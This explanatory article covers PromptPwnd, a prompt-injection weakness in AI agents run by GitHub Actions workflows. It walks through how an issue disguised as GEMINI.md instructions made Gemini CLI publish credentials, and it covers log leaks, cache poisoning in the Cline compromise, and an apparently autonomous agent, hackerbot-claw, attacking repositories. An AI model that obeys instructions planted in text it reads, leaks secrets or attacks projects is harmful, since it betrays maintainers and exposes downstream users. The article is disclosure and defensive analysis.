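# PromptPwnd: prompt injection against AI agents in GitHub Actions

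## What is PromptPwnd, and what did Aikido Security report?

PromptPwnd is a weakness in automated software pipelines that use AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit project data. Rein Daelman disclosed it for the software security company Aikido Security on 4 December 2025, in *PromptPwnd*. Daelman found that a stranger can write instructions into a public bug report or code submission on GitHub, and an agent processing the text may follow them. Because the agent often has the project's credentials, it can then leak them or change the project.

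Daelman had shown this on a private copy of Google's gemini-cli repository, using test credentials, and Google fixed the fault within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido also said the flaw affected at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies, meaning that they ran the vulnerable kind of workflow. Daelman did not report any break-ins, and wrote that only some of the workflows had a confirmed path to exploitation.

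### Issues, workflows and tokens

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which store a project's files and their history. People outside a project mostly interact with it through issues and pull requests. An issue is a message to the maintainers, usually a bug report or a request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, with a title and a description, which a maintainer can accept or reject. Neither requires write access, the permission to change the repository itself. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), any account can file an issue, any contributor can write a pull request description, and anyone who can see the repository can comment.

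Maintainers can close these routes to outsiders. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced in June that a repository's administrators can limit new issues to people with write access, as they already could for pull requests. However, a project that uses the setting no longer receives bug reports from most of its users through the issue tracker.

GitHub Actions runs a project's CI/CD pipeline, the automation that builds, tests and releases software whenever something changes. According to GitHub, a maintainer adds a file called a workflow to the repository. The file specifies an event, such as a pull request or a new issue, and lists the steps to run when it occurs. GitHub then starts a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine, which carries out the steps in order. Each step is either a script the maintainer wrote or an action, a reusable component that often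 comes from somebody else. One of GitHub's examples is a workflow that labels each new issue.

That example doesn't involve AI, but it already has the feature PromptPwnd depends on. By opening an issue, a stranger can start a program on a machine that runs jobs for the project, without a maintainer's approval.

The program usually needs credentials. A secret is a credential that a workflow can use, such as a key for a cloud service or for the AI model's provider. GitHub also provides the GITHUB_TOKEN, creating a new one at the start of every job (a group of steps that share a runner). The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. This limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token, though one who acts quickly may still have enough time. An API key for an outside service, however,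 does not expire when the job ends.

Pull requests from outsiders get some extra protection because they typically come from a fork, which is the outsider's own copy of the repository. A workflow that starts on the ordinary pull request event does not receive the repository's secrets when the request comes from a fork. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked live workflows, and they had to switch Google's workflow to the `pull_request_target` trigger before pull requests from forks could access secrets. The workflow that Daelman tested started from an issue and had access to secrets.

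Attacks on pipelines were already in the news when Aikido disclosed PromptPwnd in December 2025. A week earlier, Aikido had reported on Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack that stole secrets from infected software packages to spread. According to Daelman, the attackers began by exploiting a GitHub Actions vulnerability to steal credentials from the AsyncAPI and PostHog projects.

### Why maintainers bring in agents

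The main reason is workload. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total, and GitHub grew by 55 per cent over those four months. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) presented the new limit on issues as a way for project owners to respond to the same pressure by controlling who can create work for them.

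A language model can do much of this work. Maintainers use agents to sort and label new issues, summarise long threads, answer users' questions, suggest fixes and draft release notes. Other agents review pull requests, and some write the code requested in an issue. Typically, the maintainer writes a short instruction, such as a request to analyse the issue, and the workflow pastes the issue's title and body below it.

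Most of the large AI companies now supply a ready-made action for running AI agents in GitHub workflows. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. One repository can contain several of these files, and whether a workflow is vulnerable depends on how its maintainer has configured the action. Still, the counts show that the practice is common and that Anthropic's action is by far the most popular of the three.

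An agent in this position reads text from strangers, has access to private credentials and can publish what it writes. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Isbarov and colleagues treat it as the precondition for the attacks they study. It is hard to avoid in issue triage, because the agent has to read issues and is of little use unless it can add labels or post comments.

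### Prompt injection and script injection

Prompt injection means putting text in material that a model reads so that the model follows the text as an instruction. Isbarov and colleagues trace the idea to 2022 work by Perez and Ribeiro on input that users typed themselves. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues extended it to instructions planted in third-party material that a model retrieves, and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and code-completion services. The attack is possible because a model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

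GitHub users had known about a related problem, script injection, for years. GitHub's *Script injections* gives the example of a workflow that checks how a pull request's title begins. GitHub inserts the title into the script before the script runs. If the title contains a quotation mark in the right place, the mark ends the quoted text and the shell runs the rest of the title as a command. The attacker therefore has to write valid shell code. A maintainer can prevent the attack by passing the title in an environment variable, a named value that the shell handles as data.

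Prompt injection needs no valid code. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as semantic influence, meaning that ordinary sentences in an issue can steer the agent once they appear beside the maintainer's own instructions. Passing the issue text through an environment variable does not help, because the model still reads it. Google's workflow used environment variables for the issue's title and body, and Daelman's attack still worked.

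Prompt injection is also hard to search for because it has no fixed syntax. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others were security reports that quoted attacks. The search would also have missed any injection worded differently or written in another language.

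Prompt injection is less reliable for the attacker than script injection, because it depends on the model following the injected instructions, whereas script injection exploits a program that behaves the same way each time. Isbarov and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly resist instructions that arrive in the body of an issue or pull request. Daelman's demonstration shows that the attack was practical on one Gemini workflow, but not how often it would work on other models.

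### The pattern and the four products

Daelman describes the attack as a sequence of four steps:

1. The workflow inserts text that an outsider controls, such as an issue body, a pull request description or a commit message, into the model's prompt.
2. The agent interprets instructions in that text as part of its task.
3. The agent uses its tools to act on the repository, for example by editing an issue, with whatever privileges the workflow has given it.
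4. If powerful secrets are within the agent's reach, it leaks or misuses them.

The sequence is useful mainly because each step depends on a choice someone made when setting up the workflow. An agent with no secrets and no tools can still follow an injected instruction, but the result may be only a poor summary. In a variant of the third step, the model only returns an answer, and a later script uses that answer in a command, so an attacker who can shape the answer can influence the script.

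The first step can also happen when the workflow does not paste the outsider's text into the prompt, because the agent can fetch the text with its own tools. Daelman found that Anthropic's agent could leak a privileged token this way. A maintainer who checks only the wording of the prompt would miss this.

Daelman named four products, and the risk differs among them. The worked demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Actions runs by default only when the person who triggered the workflow has write access. A maintainer can switch this check off for everyone, which Daelman called "extremely dangerous", adding that an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. OpenAI Codex Actions has a similar check and a second safeguard that restricts what the agent may do on the runner. According to Daelman,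 a workflow would be vulnerable only if a maintainer misconfigured both.

Daelman acknowledged that the fourth product, GitHub AI Inference, is not really the same kind of agent as the others. It becomes risky when a maintainer enables an option that connects the model to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. Here, the tools come with privileged GitHub tokens.

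Some of the press coverage blurred these differences. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reported a vulnerability affecting "most major commercial AI coding apps", and said that Aikido had published simple commands that could override the defaults in Claude Code and Codex. The overrides are settings in the project's own workflow, which an outsider without write access cannot change. For these two products, the danger is therefore to projects whose maintainers have already opened the agent to the public. But maintainers can have an ordinary reason to do this, because a triage agent is of little use if it ignores issues from the public.

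### Was Aikido first?

Daelman's post makes both stronger and weaker claims about how new the work is. The summary calls it the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise CI/CD pipelines, and says that Aikido was the first to identify and disclose the pattern. Further down, Daelman calls the work "one of the first verified instances". eSecurity Planet repeated the strongest wording in its 4 December article, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. CyberScoop quoted the more modest wording and pointed out that earlier research had already shown agents taking outside data as instructions. According to CyberScoop, Daelman's claim to novelty was evidence that the problem affected real software projects on platforms like GitHub.

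The rival claim comes from Aonan Guan, a security researcher who worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on similar attacks, which Guan named "Comment and Control". Guan told Anthropic about them before Aikido published anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received the submission in October 2025 and paid a reward in November. Guan did not publish an account until 15 April 2026, according to the date on ThreatCluster's copy of the post (2026).

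It is less clear who reported to Google first. *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a secondary account by VibecodedThis, says that Google resolved Guan's case between October and November 2025, but not when Guan submitted it. Daelman gives no date for Aikido's report. It must have reached Google before 4 December, because the post announcing the flaw also announces the fix. The four-day figure measures only how quickly Google acted after learning of the flaw.

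Aikido published more than four months before Guan. Guan may well have reported to Anthropic first, since Aikido has given no date earlier than October for its own work. The available dates do not show who reported to Google first. This record supports the wording "one of the first verified instances", but Aikido's claim to have been first to identify the pattern is doubtful because Guan had a working attack on an Anthropic tool by October.

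Guan's own claim is narrower. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* quotes Guan calling the work the "first public cross-vendor demonstration", meaning that the same method had worked on agents from three companies. That is compatible with Aikido's earlier publication, because Daelman had named products from four vendors and described tests on Claude, but had published a full worked attack only for Gemini CLI.

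## How could a GitHub issue make an AI agent leak secrets?

Google develops Gemini CLI in the public repository gemini-cli, and in 2025 it used the agent to triage issues filed there. The triage workflow used run-gemini-cli, Google's ready-made action. Daelman reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities, and published enough of the workflow to show how an issue could lead to a leak.

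### From a bug report to a published key

When a stranger opened an issue, GitHub started the workflow without waiting for a maintainer. The workflow copied the issue's title and body into two environment variables and inserted both into the prompt. The maintainers had written the prompt as a numbered list of steps, and one step was to review the title and body.

The agent had access to three credentials:

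- an API key for Gemini
- an access token for Google Cloud
- a GITHUB_TOKEN with read and write permissions that covered issues and pull requests

The workflow allowed the AI agent to run only four shell commands: one that prints text, and three that view, comment on and edit issues.

Daelman's test issue began like an ordinary bug report, followed by a block of text that imitated an addition to GEMINI.md, the file where a project keeps standing instructions for the agent. In that block, Daelman instructed the agent to replace the issue's body with the Gemini key and the GitHub token after completing the maintainers' steps. The model treated the block as genuine instructions and made the edit. On a public repository, anyone who viewed the issue could have read both credentials. Daelman wrote that the same method could also have leaked the Google Cloud token.

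Daelman ran the test on a private fork with test credentials and did not access any valid Google token. The test therefore shows that the workflow's settings allowed a leak, but not what an attacker could have done with Google's real credentials. Daelman did not say how many attempts the attack took. Google fixed the workflow after the report, which suggests that it considered the real repository exposed too.

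### Why two precautions failed

Google's workflow already had two sensible precautions, the environment variables and the short list of tools.

The environment variables protected the shell from script injection. A script that uses a variable contains the variable's name, not the stranger's text, so punctuation in that text cannot turn any of it into a command.

But the workflow then gave the text to a model, and a prompt has nothing like a variable to keep that text separate from the instructions. Google's prompt put quotation marks around the title and body, but a language model can still follow instructions inside quotation marks.

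Workflows often keep credentials in environment variables, which can make a leak easier. A shell replaces a variable's name with its value when it runs a command, so an agent can publish a key without having read it. Anthropic described this danger in its March 2026 release notes for Claude Code Action. In workflows open to outsiders, Anthropic began removing its own and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of any command the agent runs. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude's file-reading tool could still reach the API key.

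The list of tools failed because it controlled which commands the agent could run, but not what the agent wrote with them. An agent that can edit an issue to correct its title can also add a password to it. Removing the editing command would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have put the password in a comment.

An agent that cannot post anything may still leak secrets through the workflow run's log. Anthropic warns in *Security*, its guidance for Claude Code Action, that these logs are public when the repository is public. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz describes testing this route on a Gemini triage workflow. An earlier step had saved Google Cloud credentials in a file on the runner. Wiz opened an issue with a request that looked like routine work on the project's changelog. Gemini declined to create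 the new issue Wiz requested, but still printed the credentials in the log.

### What the stolen credentials are worth

A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the job ends, and a triage job may finish soon after the agent has edited the issue, so an attacker would probably need a program that watched the issue and used the token immediately. According to GitHub, a token can last up to 24 hours on a self-hosted runner, a machine that the project provides, compared with six hours on GitHub's own machines.

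The token's permissions determine what the thief can do in that time. Write access to issues and pull requests would let them rewrite or relabel other people's reports and post comments with the workflow's authority, and write access to the repository's contents would let them change code. Google warns in *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* that even a token with reduced permissions can be dangerous, for example if it can still control the project's workflows. In a later finding about the same repository, Lisichkin (2026) reported for Pillar Security in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that an outsider could go from a public issue to a full supply-chain compromise of gemini-cli, which would have put the software's users at risk.

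An API key for a model provider does not usually give a thief access to the project's code, but it lets them run models at the owner's expense until someone revokes it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that a key deleted from GitHub's secrets stays valid until its owner also deletes it in Anthropic's console. A maintainer who finds a leaked key in an issue therefore has to cancel it with the provider, even after removing the issue, because someone may already have copied the key.

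A personal access token, which a user creates, is probably the worst GitHub credential to expose. Depending on its permissions, it can allow the same actions as a GITHUB_TOKEN, and like an API key it can stay valid long after a job ends. Anthropic advises against using one in workflows open to outsiders. Because the token stays the same from run to run, an attacker could recover it bit by bit through repeated injections. Anthropic says limiting the agent's tools slows this down but may not prevent it.

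Cloud credentials vary more in what they can reach, and Daelman did not say what the Google Cloud token in the demonstration could access. Wiz considers the credential files that cloud login actions leave on a runner often more damaging to leak than ordinary API keys, because many give access to a company's infrastructure. Similar files can hold private SSH keys or passwords for software registries. Wiz also found that the default models at the time were very careful with secrets supplied through GitHub but did not recognise these files as sensitive. A model that is careful with passwords may therefore still leak one that an earlier step saved under an unfamiliar name.

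### How the four products differ

Anyone could attempt the Gemini attack because run-gemini-cli did not check who had triggered it. The table compares the four products Daelman named. Its last column combines Daelman's findings with the vendors' documentation and Wiz's review of each action's default tools.

| Product | Caller check by default? | Setting that removes it | What an injected agent could reach |
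|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes, the user needs write access | `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` | The workflow's GitHub token, the repository's files and any tools the maintainer has allowed |
| Codex Action | Yes, the user needs write access | `allow-users: "*"` | Workspace files and a sandboxed shell; secrets in memory as well if `safety-strategy` is `unsafe` |
| run-gemini-cli | No | None needed | Files, permitted shell commands and GitHub operations; in Google's own workflow, three credentials |
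| AI Inference | No | None needed | Only its own answer by default; with `enable-github-mcp: true`, GitHub data that the supplied token can read |

A maintainer can let specific users without write access trigger Claude Code Action by listing them in `allowed_non_write_users`, or let anyone trigger it by entering an asterisk. Anthropic requires the maintainer to supply a GitHub token in both cases, instead of using the Claude app's token, which can change code, issues and pull requests. Anthropic recommends the workflow's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so the possible damage depends largely on the permissions set in the workflow file. It calls the setting risky and suggests it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues.

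Besides the caller check, Codex Action has a `safety-strategy` setting that controls the agent's privileges on the runner. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* explains that the default value, `drop-sudo`, removes administrator rights before Codex starts and for the rest of the job. Without those rights, Codex cannot search the memory of other programs for the API key. The `unsafe` value leaves the rights in place, and OpenAI recommends it only when the maintainer fully trusts the prompt. Windows runners support only `unsafe`.

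A third value, `read-only`, is easy to misread. It stops Codex from changing files or using the network, but Codex keeps its elevated privileges and might still read the key from memory. OpenAI therefore warns against relying on `read-only` alone to protect secrets.

Claude Code Action and Codex Action also have settings for bots that can undo the caller check. Wiz found that workflows admitting all bots also admitted any GitHub App, including one an attacker had just created. The actions recognised bots by their account names and did not check whether the project had installed the app.

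Maintainers who use run-gemini-cli have to restrict access in the workflow itself, for instance with a condition that only project members can meet. Daelman's attack did not require anyone to switch off a protection. Google advises maintainers to decide whether a workflow handles text from outsiders and, if so, to limit its tools and permissions.

Daelman's warning about AI Inference concerned `enable-github-mcp`, the option that connects the model to GitHub's MCP server. According to a March 2026 copy of the action's documentation, the connection is read-only and does not accept the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN, so the maintainer must supply another token. These limits narrow the risk, but read-only access could still cause a leak if that token covered private repositories and a later step published the model's answer. AI Inference is now mostly of historical interest because GitHub (2026) retired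 GitHub Models, the service behind it, on 30 July.

### Text the agent finds for itself

A caller check tests who started the agent, but not who wrote the text it reads. If a maintainer asks Claude to deal with a stranger's issue, the check passes because the maintainer has write access, and Claude then reads what the stranger wrote. Anthropic advises maintainers to review the raw text from outside contributors first, because it may contain instructions that are invisible on the page. The action removes several kinds of hidden text, but Anthropic expects people to find new ways to hide it.

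Scheduled workflows have a similar gap because Anthropic's write-access check does not apply to events without a human author, such as a timer. A nightly job that summarises open issues can therefore take in text written by strangers.

Daelman found that Claude could leak a privileged token after using its own tools to fetch an outsider's text, which is relevant to both cases. This evidence is weaker than the Gemini demonstration because Daelman did not publish a full example or the number of attempts. But the mechanism is plausible because the model receives tool output as input, just as it does the prompt.

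Daelman's result suggests that having the agent fetch an issue's text itself is not enough protection if the agent also has a valuable token and somewhere to publish that token. This casts some doubt on advice from Wang and colleagues, who suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the contents with a restricted command. They consider this safer than pasting the text into the prompt. It keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions and may make them easier for a model to recognise as outside material.

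### Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script

In the Gemini demonstration, the agent used its own tools to leak secrets. Wang and colleagues call this path Prompt-to-Agent, where untrusted text reaches an agent's prompt and can steer what the agent does. In the other path, Prompt-to-Script, the text shapes the model's output, which a later script acts on. This kind of attack can work even if the model has no tools.

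Wang and colleagues illustrate both with a simplified version of a workflow from openai/codex, the repository for OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow labels new issues in two jobs. The first gives the issue's title and body to Codex and asks for a list of suitable labels. The second takes the list and runs a script that adds each label to the issue. The workflow sets `allow-users` to an asterisk, so anyone can start it by opening an issue.

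The Prompt-to-Agent path is in the first job, where a stranger's issue could make Codex use its tools for something other than choosing labels. The Prompt-to-Script path runs through both jobs. Codex only has to return the labels the stranger wants, and the second job applies them with its own permission to edit issues. The script works as intended, but it acts on a list that an outsider has influenced.

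The simplified workflow opens the caller check but leaves `safety-strategy` alone, so it does not meet Daelman's condition for Codex, that a maintainer must misconfigure both settings. The two accounts are compatible if Daelman meant only the theft of secrets, which `safety-strategy` helps to prevent. Wang and colleagues also count less serious effects, such as a wrong label, which is usually a nuisance but could matter more in a project where labels trigger other workflows.

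Prompt-to-Script can be much more serious when the script inserts the model's answer directly into a command. Wang and colleagues found this in a template that GitHub offered for summarising new issues. AI Inference wrote a one-paragraph summary, and GitHub placed it between quotation marks in a shell script that posted it as a comment. The model had no tools, but if a stranger could get it to include a quotation mark in the right place, the shell would run the rest of the summary as a command. That step also had a GITHUB_TOKEN with permission to change issues.

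An environment variable does help in this case. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary to the script through a variable, so the shell no longer treated the summary as code. But the model reads the issue, so a stranger might still influence the summary's content.

A script that acts on a model's choices needs to check each one appropriately. Wang and colleagues found an example workflow in Google's run-gemini-cli repository that asked Gemini to return issue numbers and labels for each issue. The workflow checked that the labels were valid, but not that the numbers belonged to the issues it had sent to the model. A stranger's issue could therefore cause the script to relabel a different issue or pull request.

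## Which repositories were exposed, and has anyone been attacked this way?

Daelman promised to add details as owners fixed their workflows, but the post still names only one affected repository, Google's gemini-cli. Aikido did not identify the five or more Fortune 500 companies, so outsiders cannot check the count. Daelman acknowledged that some of the vulnerable workflows were open only to people with collaborator permissions, so outsiders also cannot tell whether a stranger could have attacked those companies.

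Aikido also sells a scanner for this flaw, and its post recommends the scanner as the first way to check a repository, so the company benefits if the flaw seems common. Its count could still be right, but a survey that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 is better evidence because they explained how they chose the workflows and what they counted as vulnerable.

### A survey of 13,392 workflows

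Wang and colleagues gathered 1,033 actions from GitHub's "AI-assisted" category and from keyword searches. They then found 13,392 workflows that used these actions, in 10,792 public repositories. To check them all, they wrote TaintAWI, a program that reads a workflow file and traces how a stranger's text can pass from an issue or pull request into a model's prompt, and from the model's answer into later scripts. The program discards a path if a caller check or a similar condition keeps outsiders from starting the workflow.

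TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7 per cent of the workflows in the survey. These were in 440 repositories. Other people had already reported 153 of the flaws, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown.

In 86.5 per cent of the exploitable workflows, the untrusted text came from the title or body of an issue. Pull request titles and descriptions accounted for 10.1 per cent, and comments for about 5 per cent. Prompt-to-Script paths appeared in 84.5 per cent of the workflows, and 20.8 per cent had a Prompt-to-Agent path like the one in the gemini-cli demonstration. Some had both. In a typical vulnerable workflow, therefore, anyone could open an issue, a model summarised or labelled it, and a script used the result.

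GitHub's AI Inference accounted for 79.2 per cent of the exploitable cases, although Anthropic's action was far more popular. One reason is that 93 of the 519 flagged workflows had copied the old, vulnerable version of GitHub's template for summarising issues. The table compares how many workflows used each action with how many the researchers judged exploitable.

| Action | Built-in caller check? | Workflows in the survey | Judged exploitable | Share |
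|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |

Anthropic's base action is a simpler version of its Claude Code Action without the caller check, and its share of exploitable workflows was about 35 times as high. The missing check probably explains much of the difference, because few maintainers add one of their own, though people may also use the two actions for different jobs. TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach a model and have some effect. A check built into the action protected 335 of them, while only 56 had an effective check in the workflow itself.

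The 3.7 per cent figure is also out of date. GitHub has since retired the service behind AI Inference, so the 393 workflows that used it presumably no longer get a response from the model. Excluding them from the survey leaves 103 exploitable cases among roughly 12,600 workflows, or about 0.8 per cent.

### What "exploitable" means here

Wang and colleagues read the workflow files but did not attack the repositories. They called a workflow exploitable if they found an open path from a stranger's text, through a model, to something that could have an effect. Such a path does not show that the model would follow an injected instruction. They also acknowledge that some paths may be hard to use in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs.

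Many of the repositories were probably little used. When choosing which of the 343 new cases to report first, the researchers picked 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither.

In 78.8 per cent of the 496 cases, an attacker could have changed something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. In 61.9 per cent, an attacker could have reached shell commands or other tools, which is usually more serious.

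On the other hand, the survey missed some vulnerable workflows. It did not cover private repositories, where large companies keep much of their code. It probably also missed cases where the agent fetches a stranger's text with its own tools, because TaintAWI looked for text that the workflow passes to the prompt. And it covered only part of public GitHub. In September, Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files for Claude Code Action, almost six times as many as the survey included, though some of the difference may be due to growth.

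### Projects that confirmed a flaw

Reporting the flaws was slow work. Of the 187 repositories or workflows that Wang and colleagues put first, 102 had no private way to receive a security report, so the researchers asked the maintainers to set one up before giving any details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they published, maintainers had responded in 26 cases and had accepted or fixed 24. These are the best-known projects on the list:

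| Repository | What it is | AI action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| openai/codex | OpenAI's coding agent | Codex Action | Acknowledged |
| dyad-sh/dyad | A tool for building apps with AI | Claude Code Base Action | Fixed |
| OWASP/mastg | A guide to testing the security of mobile apps | AI Inference | Fixed |
| MIC-DKFZ/nnUNet | Software for analysing medical images | Claude Code Action | Fixed |
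| meshtastic/firmware | Software for long-range mesh radios | AI Inference | Accepted, two workflows |
| InternLM/xtuner | A toolkit for training language models | Claude Code Action | Fixed |
| google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli | Google's action for Gemini CLI | run-gemini-cli | Fixed |
| commons-app/apps-android-commons | An Android app for Wikimedia Commons | AI Inference | Fixed |

The flaws in nnUNet and xtuner also received CVE numbers, which identify them in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A maintainer's confirmation is stronger evidence than the researchers' review alone because the maintainer knows how the project uses the workflow, but it does not mean that anyone had attacked the project.

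### How Aikido's detection rules performed

Aikido released free rules that search workflow files for the flaw. Wang and colleagues ran them on the same 13,392 workflows. The rules raised 1,658 alerts, which covered 73 of the 496 exploitable cases.

The rules mainly look for a stranger's text placed directly in a prompt and for a few risky Claude settings. They do not follow the model's answer into later scripts, so they could not find the Prompt-to-Script paths that made up most of the 496. They found 73 (71 per cent) of the 103 cases with a Prompt-to-Agent path, the kind they were built to find. Three other scanners each found between 66 and 78 of these cases.

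The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its alerts. TaintAWI could not miss any of them, and real flaws that only Aikido's rules had found did not count. To partly address this, the researchers sampled 400 alerts raised by the four other tools but not by TaintAWI, and found 13 real flaws. If Aikido's alerts were typical of that sample, its rules would have caught roughly 50 real flaws that are not among the 496.

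Even with those 50, more than nine in ten of Aikido's alerts would be false alarms. A maintainer with one or two workflows can check them quickly, but a company with hundreds of repositories would have many to sort through. A clean result also provides little reassurance if a script uses the model's answer.

### The Cline compromise

The best-documented real attack involved Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, 17 days after Aikido's post, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Claude Code Action to respond to new issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow let any GitHub user trigger Claude, which Daelman had warned against, and let Claude run shell commands.

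*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how the security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. Khan reported it on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then tried to reach a Cline developer, the chief executive and the company's security address. The only response was a reply with a ticket number, which looked automated. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The company later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

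Khan had tested the injection on a copy of the repository. Claude followed the instructions in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many there were. The triage job could read the code and edit issues, and its only other credential was an Anthropic API key, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores files so that later jobs do not have to download them again. An attacker who controlled the triage job could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and then take that job's publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

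Cline had limited the triage job's GitHub permissions, as Anthropic advises, but this was not enough because the cache still connected the job to a more privileged one.

Someone tried an injection before Khan's disclosure. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, assembled a timeline from public GitHub records. On 28 January an account called "glthub-actions", which imitates the name of GitHub's own automation account, copied the Cline repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue containing injected instructions. About five minutes later it closed the issue and retitled it "user error".

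Khan then saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool that Khan had published. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and on OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

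Cline later explained that its staff had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and missed the exposed one. They checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed token.

On 17 February someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but an added script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. StepSecurity, which monitors npm packages, pointed out that a user account had published the release by hand, without the usual record linking a package to its source code. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

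The harm appears to have been small. The Hacker News (2026) reported StepSecurity's estimate of about 4,000 downloads and quoted Microsoft, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. It also quoted a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reported roughly 4,000 developer systems, a stronger claim than 4,000 downloads because one person or automated service can download a package many times.

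An attacker could have done far more damage with the same access. Snyk, a security company that has a partnership with Cline, notes in *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that an attacker could have sent a malicious update to Cline's editor extension. Many developers' machines would have installed it automatically, giving the attacker access to their code and passwords. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

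### How the token was probably stolen

Cline has confirmed that its triage workflow was open to prompt injection, that its npm token was exposed, and that a third party used the token to publish version 2.3.0. It says only that an attacker "could" use an issue to reach the release credentials.

There is strong but indirect evidence that someone stole the token by this route. The injected issue appeared on 28 January, the signs of cache tampering began three days later, and the anonymous email came a week after those signs ended. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the cache attack had started there. The log of the triage run on 28 January would show whether Claude followed the injected instructions.

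*Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's investigation, leaves open whether "glthub-actions" published the release or someone else did after obtaining the stolen tokens. The attacker's identity and motive are unknown.

Several accounts go further than this evidence supports. The Hacker News described the full chain and wrote that this was "exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the workflow, which is closer to what Cline and Khan have established.

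### Other attempts

Press coverage often mentions Cline together with hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude. According to InfoQ (2026), it attacked projects from Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others between 21 and 28 February, and ran its own code in five of seven repositories. These attacks were mostly a different problem from PromptPwnd. At awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, the account exploited a workflow that gave outsiders' pull requests too much privilege, which can be done even if the project uses no AI agent.

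The account did try prompt injection on at least one project, which Orca Security identifies as ambient-code/platform. It used config-file injection, in which a pull request changes a file that the agent loads as instructions from its owner. The Next Web reports that Claude, which was reviewing the code, detected the attempt and refused.

Microsoft has also seen injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one, the attacker put the instructions in a comment that was hidden on the issue's web page but visible to the model. In another, the attacker targeted a copy of a large documentation project. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing which injections worked before using or disclosing them.

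## How did the vendors respond, and which defences work?

Google and Anthropic fixed several reported flaws within about a week, but the fixes were often narrow and researchers kept finding other ways to attack. In tests on live workflows, the only defence that stopped every attack by itself was refusing to run the agent for outsiders, which also makes the agent much less useful.

### What the vendors changed

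Google is the only vendor known to have acted on Aikido's report. Daelman wrote that Aikido had notified the affected vendors, but described only Google's fix. CyberScoop asked OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub for comment, and its article includes no reply from them. Those companies made their documented changes later, mostly after reports from other researchers.

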